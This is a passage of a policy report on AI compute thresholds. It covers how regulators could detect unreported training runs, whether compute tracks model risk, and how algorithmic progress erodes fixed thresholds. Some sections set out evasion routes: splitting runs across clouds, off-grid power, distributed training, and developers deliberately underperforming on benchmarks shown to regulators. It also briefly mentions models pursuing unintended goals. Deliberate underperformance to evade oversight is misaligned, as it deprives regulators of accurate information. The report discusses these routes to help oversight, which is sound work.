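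Under current laws, the most likely offender is a well-known company that trains in a well-known data centre and doesn't report one of its runs. The regulator knows where the chips are but not what they were used for. Secret data centres matter more for a treaty between rival states, because a government might be hiding one.

A European regulator can also work backwards from a released model, because the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market. The American state laws apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, even if the developer only uses it internally, in which case there is no released model to examine.

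### How many chips a hidden run needs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has identified the buildings that house the chips in only 15% of cases, though it looked only for the largest sites.

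Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, which gives a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million NVIDIA H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days, so this ceiling is too high to be very reassuring.

The table shows how long smaller clusters would take. It assumes that each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about half an H100's peak.

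| H100s in one place | What an outsider could notice | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 2 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Industrial cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 23 days | 7 to 8 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital | 7 to 8 months | 6 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 years | 63 years |

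Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly possible down to about 10,000 H100s and gets much worse below that. A cluster of 5,000 would take about six and a half weeks to pass the EU threshold and 15 months to pass the American one. Frontier runs usually last four months at most, and to reach the American threshold of 10^26 in that time, a developer would need about 19,000 chips in one place. Searching for buildings therefore works better for the American threshold than for the European one.

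### Who rents and who owns the chips

Cloud companies could identify any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Erben and colleagues suggest that the companies record the customer's corporate structure, its real owners and what it wants the chips for, much as European banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. The regulator could look up these records when it suspects that someone has released a model without notifying it, or require cloud companies to report certain customers.

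Ansari considers it simple for a single cloud company to detect an unreported training run, and rates this as achievable in the near term. The difficulty is coordination between companies, because a customer can spread its work over several of them, as money launderers split deposits. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that the developers of BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

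One remedy is for each cloud company to keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at some fraction of the legal threshold. At the speed assumed above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. If the alert came at a quarter of that, a customer could rent 1.3 million hours from each of five companies and pass the threshold without triggering an alert. The companies would have to pool their totals to detect this.

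Cloud companies can't identify a developer that trains on its own chips, so a regulator would also need a register of large clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest compiling one from public statements (Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), mandatory disclosure, and chip sellers' reports of large sales. This is feasible because few organisations own enough chips to pass the EU threshold.

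A regulator's ability to find an unreported training run depends heavily on the size at which companies must report their clusters. The revoked US order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with half that many would not have had to report its cluster and could have used it to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks.

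### Looking for the building

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a regulator can look for large ones by their cooling equipment in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so towers next to a small building stand out. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket.

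The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish that limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records also offer a clue, because a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site with only 100 chips has a load like that of any of millions of ordinary businesses. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for finding large computing sites, but found no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

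An operator can stay out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling machinery could help confirm an underground site, but only if someone already knows roughly where to put them.

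Even after a successful search, the regulator knows only where a data centre is, because from above, one that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues also worry that this kind of monitoring is intrusive, and think it may be best kept as a last resort against high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud.

### Following the chips

A regulator could track chips instead of searching for buildings. Under a chip registry, each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and its owners would record every transfer from the factory until the chip was destroyed. This is more practical than it sounds because the chips depend on a small number of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes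 the most advanced chip-printing machines.

If a registry covered every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the registry began, but that search would have to cover the 20 million chips already sold. Ansari rates registries as near-term, and adds that customs data can already reveal some shipments that pass through third countries to avoid export controls. Unlike nuclear material, chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with passive sensors.

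Registered chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method would show that a chip registered in Singapore had moved to another continent, but it wouldn't show what the chip was doing.

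Similar questions could show whether a chip was busy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends these questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be working on an undeclared run or on something legitimate, so the auditor would have to compare the late answers with the work the owner had declared.

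The most ambitious idea is a chip designed to stop working in an unlicensed run. In one design that Ansari reviews, the small security circuits proposed for counting operations would also count down an allowance of computation and shut down the chip's essential functions at zero, unless the owner had obtained a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari suspects that circuits protected against physical attacks would need more transistors. Chips already in use would not have the circuits.

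### Models that look too good

A regulator can also try to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as Erben and colleagues propose. This could expose unreported runs as well as under-reported ones. If a model's scores suggest 3 × 10^25 FLOP and nobody has notified the Commission of it, its provider may have concealed a run. The test works wherever the developer trained the model.

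But a high score can also come from better methods. A company whose methods are three times as efficient as average could match the scores of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify the regulator. Distillation can have the same effect, and a regulator can't tell from the score whether the model learned from another company's public product or from an unreported model of the developer's own.

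False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 models have not been reported, and five of them used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the test flags four of those five and one in ten of the others, the regulator has 13 or 14 models to investigate, and about ten of their developers have done nothing wrong. A flag is enough to justify asking for training records, which the AI Office can already do, but not to support a fine.

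The test can also miss a guilty developer. Erben and colleagues note, about benchmarks generally, that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. Doing this to a commercial product would hurt its sales, because buyers look at the same benchmarks, but the developer could avoid most of that loss by showing regulators a weaker version than it sold.

### People who know about the run

Satellites can't detect an undeclared run by a known company in a known building, but a whistleblower can report it. Erben and colleagues propose protecting employees of both cloud companies and AI developers, since either might notice such a run. This method needs no new technology and little money, and an EU directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

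Relying on whistleblowers to reveal unreported runs leaves two gaps. Smaller sites are harder to detect from outside and also employ fewer people, so fewer witnesses could report their runs. And many of the engineers who know about large runs work outside Europe, where the EU's whistleblower directive probably offers little protection against retaliation.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid building one large, visible cluster by linking several small ones. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could in principle pass 10^25 FLOP in 23 days, and none of them would stand out in a satellite image. The main obstacle is that chips training one model together normally exchange results constantly, and internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

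Newer methods let each site train for longer before synchronising with the others. Ansari reports that the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Llama 3.1 405B has forty times as many parameters, and the researchers Ansari cites say it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. If it does, Ansari warns, large runs could become harder to detect by their physical signs within a decade.

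As long as developers need specialised chips from a handful of factories to train frontier models, a government can track those chips in a registry and leave other computers alone. Spreading a run over ten sites doesn't remove any chip from the registry, and it requires more leases, shipments and staff. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari quotes, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. That objection would be decisive if developers could train frontier models on ordinary computers.

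### What two reviews from 2026 found

Ansari surveyed research published between 2022 and 2026 on compute governance and chip security, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and assigned each mechanism one of four grades. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. Engineers could build "near-term" mechanisms without basic research. Mechanisms graded "requires R&D" are plausible but have no prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build the "speculative" ones. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

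Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits national regulation, an agreement between two states, a wider treaty and industry self-regulation. Ansari concludes that national regulators can manage with existing tools, while a treaty would depend most on the least mature ones, such as computation counters built into chips. These counters can be imposed because chip manufacturing is now concentrated, but that concentration might be ending by the time enough chips had them. Ansari estimates that it will end between 2032 and 2036.

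The grades are one author's reading of the literature, and the gap looks smaller for finding undeclared runs than for treaties in general. Physical inspections, power monitoring and chip registries also score well for treaties, and each either is usable now, at least in rough form, or needs only ordinary engineering.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They then asked how small a facility could be before the measures for each task stopped working. As facilities get smaller, the measures for finding hidden chips fail first. Monitoring inside a known facility covers each chip individually, so it still works under a lower compute limit, though it becomes more expensive.

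Only four of the eight proposals set compute limits. Miotti's and Aguirre's would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. Al Ramiah's would ban it above 10^25. The strictest is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Their proposal would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it above 10^22.

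The lower the limit, the harder it is to find an unreported run. Reaching 10^27 in under eight months takes 100,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in 23 days, and 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, could reach 10^22 in two weeks. No search from outside would find 16 chips, so Scher and colleagues' plan relies on moving chips into monitored facilities. Limits are also likely to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

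Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after one caught the other.

### What other governments would have to agree to

| Method | Readiness | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying cloud customers | Near-term | Matching rules in other countries, and shared totals |
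| Register of large clusters | Usable now | Disclosure rules wherever the clusters are |
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | None |
| Electricity records | Usable now, roughly | Access to foreign utilities' records |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Participation by chipmaking and importing countries |
| Location checks | Near-term | Cooperation from chipmakers; access to chips abroad |
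| Limits built into chips | Years away | A decision on who issues the licences |
| Models that look too good | Usable now | None, if the model is available to test |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | Legal protection where the employee works |

Rules on cloud customers might not need a treaty. Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Licences built into chips are the hardest to agree on, because whoever issues them could switch off another country's computers. One proposal would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

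Belfield would use access to chips as the incentive to join. An international agency would certify each country's AI rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Chips would first get identifiers and a registry, then random audits, and later built-in security features. The incentive is weaker for a country that expects to make its own chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it could buy under licence while it tried to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

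The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in August 2026 that agreements can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It wants American intelligence agencies to look for them with satellites, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales. It also recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. By its optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

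Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that are under way. Amodo's own pilot records network traffic on a rack of NVIDIA chips. In the other, a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. Amodo builds verification hardware and has an interest in promoting it. Both pilots test ways to check machines that the inspector already knows about, so they don't help find hidden ones.

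Governments have so far agreed more about controlling chips than about verifying their use. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories include South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML. A chip registry would have large gaps without those two countries.

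On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. To enforce them, officials will need to know who is renting chips in other countries. A regulator would need the same information to find an unreported run on rented machines.

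## Does more training compute mean a more dangerous model?

A regulator could verify a developer's compute figure exactly and still not know how dangerous the model is. Compute indicates danger only if more compute produces a more capable model and a more capable model can do more harm. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition when they compare models that are far apart in compute, and weaker evidence when the models are close together. The second depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards, which a compute figure doesn't measure.

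### Compute and prediction error

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.5 to choosing among four or five.

In the chart of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, this measure is strongly linked to pre-training compute. But bigger models also tend to be newer, so some of the improvement may come from better methods. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, avoids this problem by using Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so methods had little time to improve.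 The post fits a curve to their benchmark scores and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above it.

The evidence covers only eight models from one company, and the post assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. It still supports the narrow claim that more compute gives a better model if a developer changes little besides scale.

### Single tasks are harder to predict

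Training loss averages over all kinds of text, nearly all of it harmless, while a law about catastrophic risk targets a few specific skills. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance after post-training, even when researchers pool many tasks. The pooled correlation is good enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on any one task.

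Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain tasks, though performance on some of these tasks recovered in still larger models. They also note that other skills seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it solves the task 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A tester who recorded only whether the task was solved would report a jump, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly. Planning a cyberattack is probably a task of this kind.

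Hooker (2024) goes further in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* and disputes that bigger models are reliably better. She followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, for two years. The best daily score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%, and a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM although it had 4.5% as many parameters.

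A model with fewer parameters can still use more training compute, though. If an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 5.8 × 10^23 reported for BLOOM, a model 22 times its size. So some small models that beat large ones may have used as much compute or more. Her examples are also mostly from well below 10^25 FLOP, where no law imposes safety duties on the basis of compute.

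Hooker also points out that extra scale mostly helps a model learn rare things, since small models already handle common patterns well. She sees this as an inefficient use of compute, but it is also a reason to worry about large models. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen is rare in ordinary text, so a model that learns rare things better is more likely to have it.

### GPT-5 used less compute and did better

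GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best counterexample at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, though the exact numbers are uncertain. But GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend.

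According to Epoch, around September 2024 developers found post-training methods that let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, and they used these methods in reasoning models. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

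OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because that would have taken more experiments and more time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. OpenAI's total spending on development compute probably rose, from a projected $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But much of that went into experiments, which the EU doesn't count toward a model's training compute.

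GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to a note by Epoch, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, three times is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the best models of that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

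This is a problem for one of Erben and colleagues' recommendations. In 2025 they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 caught too many older models. They wanted the threshold to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, but at 10^26 it might have covered mostly the largest ones instead.

Epoch expected the old pattern to return and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up so much of the total that developers could increase it further only by increasing total training compute. AFP reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the compute figure needed to check the prediction.

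### What else determines the danger

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because every link is imperfect. They don't estimate how strong these correlations are. As an illustration, if each were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

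Greater capability can both raise and lower risk. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but people rely on it more, so each mistake matters more. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. They add that risk depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

Specialised biological models, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, according to a 2024 estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. Their abilities depend more on good data, and researchers have not established scaling laws for them. The revoked US order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, but Hooker doubts that models became more dangerous at that level. The model xTrimoPGLM used six times as much compute without seeming much riskier than earlier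 ones. A developer could also avoid the separate threshold by keeping biological sequences to under half of the training data. None of the five laws now in force or due to start in 2027 has a separate threshold for biology, so the developer of a model like xTrimoPGLM would have no safety duties based on its compute.

**Safeguards.** Hooker compares two models trained with the same number of operations, and the one that has had safety training is much less likely to help a criminal. Safety training also adds operations, though very few if it resembles the preference training of Tülu 405B, which added about one part in 80,000. So if two models were otherwise identical, the safer one would have a slightly higher count.

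A model that can only chat is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and permission to run code. Hooker argues that risk depends on the whole system in which a company deploys a model, including search, other models and the documents a user supplies. Connecting a model to an up-to-date database takes little or no training compute, but it can greatly affect biological or cyber risks, which often depend on recent information. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as those above it.

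A faulty model does more damage if 100 million people rely on it than if a hundred researchers do. Heim and Koessler note that user numbers track the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse. User numbers don't track the danger that someone will steal a model before its release, or that it will pursue goals its developer didn't intend.

**Public weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, cut anyone off or recall the model, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Such models are small. Training one with 30 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, under a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.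 A capability that brought a large model under safety rules one year could be on home computers the next, in a model below every compute threshold for safety duties.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Heim and Koessler, both from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept most of these gaps but still defend thresholds. They argue that cruder metrics should trigger less costly and more provisional duties. In their view, regulators should use compute to determine which developers must notify them and test their models, and use the test results to determine which safeguards to require. US environmental rules similarly use the concentration of a contaminant to determine whether a site gets a full risk assessment.

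They also rate eleven possible metrics, and describe the ratings as first-pass judgements. Training compute gets "medium" for its correlation with risk but "high" for ease of measurement, ease of outside verification and resistance to circumvention. Capability tests score higher for correlation with risk but lower on the other three criteria.

Hooker wrote her essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models, including two of the small models in her examples. She argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. A threshold has no practical effect if it is set too high, and it overwhelms governments' few technical staff if it is set too low. Larger models also produce more toxic text and leak more private training data than smaller ones, even at scales far below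 any threshold.

On the last point, Heim and Koessler reply that compute should play no role. They would apply copyright and privacy duties to every general-purpose model, and address discrimination mainly where companies use AI, such as in hiring. They also say Hooker misrepresents the laws she criticises. The EU Act lets a provider show that its model poses no systemic risk, so exceeding the compute threshold starts an inquiry but does not decide its outcome.

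That answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold better than the one about dangerous models below it, because a harmless model that the filter selects can be tested and released from further duties, while a dangerous one that it misses may never be examined. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but California, New York and Illinois have no such power, so Hooker's criticism is stronger in those states.

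Evidence from later models partly supports both sides. Heim and Koessler predicted that post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5's tenfold saving comes close to refuting them but doesn't quite, because it is only one order of magnitude. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Heim co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which proposes counting reinforcement learning as well and acknowledges that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

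Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, based its argument on the claim that the best language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. That was a fair summary then, but GPT-5 later broke the pattern.

Hooker was right that better methods would let smaller models overtake larger ones, but developers have kept building large models. When she wrote, no deployed model was known to have reached 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that figure by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. A threshold that covers that many models has a practical effect, though it may cover more than the regulator can handle.

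In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two. They would pair a compute screen with measures that fit the purpose of the law. These might include a test of whether the model can find software vulnerabilities, if the concern is misuse, or the number of people who depend on the model, if the concern is social disruption. They concede that neither measure is ready, because experts don't agree on which tests to trust and developers of open models may not know who uses their models.

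They warned against generic measures of company size because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. Three months later, California nevertheless adopted its revenue test, which spares small companies but doesn't make compute a better guide to risk.

### A filter and a risk score

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use compute thresholds to trigger a pause in development, arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find failures nobody has thought of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler wrote with Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, argues that compute is too far removed from risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Tests can miss unforeseen failures, but a compute count can't find them either. A limit on compute would prevent them only by stopping large runs in general, including harmless ones.

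A compute threshold can misclassify many models and still be a useful filter. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten of them deserve close study. If a threshold selects 20 models, including eight of those ten, the regulator misses two but has only a tenth as many models to examine. It can then test those 20 to find out which are dangerous.

The evidence doesn't support using the same figures to rank the 20 models by risk. When models' compute differs a thousandfold, that difference outweighs everything else. But the EU and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, and Epoch estimates that better post-training could also save a factor of ten in compute. Ranking by compute would rate GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is better at coding and so probably at cyberattacks too.

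Comparing training compute across countries may not show which country's model is more dangerous. If the largest model in one country took 8 × 10^25 operations and the largest in another took 3 × 10^25, the first used less than three times as much compute, and better methods could easily offset or outweigh that difference. Regulators in both countries would have good reason to ask for test results, but they couldn't predict from the two figures which model's results would be worse.

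## How fast does algorithmic progress make a threshold out of date?

Better methods let some models match rivals that used ten times as much compute, and let this year's small models match the large ones of a few years ago. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to more capable models each year. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep putting more compute into their largest runs. A threshold would have to fall to keep tracking the same level of capability but rise to keep tracking only the largest runs, so whether 10^25 FLOP is now too high or too low depends on which of these lawmakers intended.

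### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency, a researcher picks a level of performance and works out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If they needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency tripled. Faster chips don't affect the result, because they don't change how many operations a model needs.

The most widely used estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI analysed the prediction errors of language models published over about a decade. They fitted a curve in which error depends on both compute and publication date, to separate the gains from scale from the gains from better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving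 time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of between 5.3 and 1.8. The chart of 231 models that Erben and colleagues reproduce comes from the same work.

In December 2025 Epoch estimated the rate of algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. A rate of 1x would mean that methods had not improved, so the range rules out very little. Estimates of how fast developers catch up with an existing model are higher, at 16x to 60x a year. They are based on the least compute with which a later model matched the score a leading model achieved at its release.

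Estimates of the rate differ partly because they use different performance measures. Post-training barely changes prediction error on ordinary text, so a rate based on that error leaves out most of the improvement that let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Benchmark scores include that improvement, but they also rise when developers train their models for the benchmark.

Catch-up figures also depend on which models researchers select. If they test fifty small models, they use the one that scored best for its size. Its developer may have trained it on a larger model's outputs, which adds little to its own compute total. The figure therefore reflects the most efficient developer, and a typical developer will be slower.

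The compute figures also contain errors. Even Epoch's most confident label allows for a factor of three either way. Suppose Epoch puts one model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another, which matches it a year later, at 10^25. Efficiency seems to have risen sixfold, but if both estimates are off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 54. That is close to Epoch's published range, though the published range may have other causes. The same errors matter much less over a longer period. If efficiency seems to have risen 216-fold in three years, the annual increase is between about 3-fold and 12.5-fold.

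A controlled experiment called an ablation study would avoid most of these problems. A researcher trains the same model with and without one new technique and compares the results. Erben and colleagues describe gathering evidence this way as prohibitively expensive, and ask whether enforcement authorities could fund a few targeted studies.

### What has happened to 10^25 since 2023

EU negotiators reached final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, three years ago. The table shows how much compute it would now take to reproduce a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then, if each estimated rate of algorithmic progress had held since.

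| Efficiency gain per year | Compute after one year | Compute after three years | Time until it drops below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 20 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 13 to 14 months |

On the 10,000-chip cluster from the first section, the original run took 23 days. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the equivalent run now takes 21 hours, and if they become 6 times as efficient, it takes less than three hours. At the faster rate, the model's training compute would also be below the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

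The bottom row can't be right over three years. A single H100 running at half its peak speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 26 hours, and nobody has trained anything close to GPT-4 on one chip in a day. The highest catch-up rates probably describe a burst of improvement over a year or two, when developers were learning to train small models well. They may still be reasonable for the next twelve months, and California has to review its definitions about once a year.

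Even the slowest of these rates is a problem for a law that aims at a fixed level of danger. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needed safety testing because of what it could do, then a model trained with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP now needs it too, even though that is only 1/27 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/270 of the American one.

### The largest runs have grown too

If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they did until 2024, they would be 64 to 125 times as large after three years. Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to spend less, but add that the cost of very large models may eventually stop this.

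A fixed threshold covers more models each year, and the models just above it become more capable. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today matches one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods, about thirteen times GPT-4's estimated compute. If it rises sixfold a year, the equivalent is 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Suppose that lawmakers in 2023 were worried about a leading model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that three models come out in 2026. A large laboratory trains one with 10^27 FLOP. A start-up trains another with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and this model is well behind the frontier but better than the 2023 model. A third, trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly equals the 2023 model. The EU threshold covers the first two but not the third. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier would exclude the start-up's model, while one who wants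 to cover everything as capable as the 2023 model would include the third.

### How many models are above each line

By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The number has certainly risen since. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

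Any current count of models above a compute threshold is rough, because most developers don't publish compute figures. Some models on Epoch's list had estimates not far above 10^25, and would drop off it if those estimates were three times too high. The count also depends on which updates are treated as separate models when a developer updates the same product every few weeks. The count for 10^26 is smaller and even less certain, because it rests almost entirely on outside estimates of the flagship models of 2025 and 2026.

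*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). It also projects that the number of new models crossing each threshold will grow every year. Under a rule that instead covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the forecast is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The forecasts extend recent trends in spending, so a slump in investment would lower all of these numbers.

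### A fixed line or a moving one

The main attraction of a relative threshold is that the number of models it covers is forecast to stay flat, close to the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues want regulators to cover. They propose two ways to update the threshold. One is to set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. The other is a regular review, with a consultation, in which officials choose a new number.

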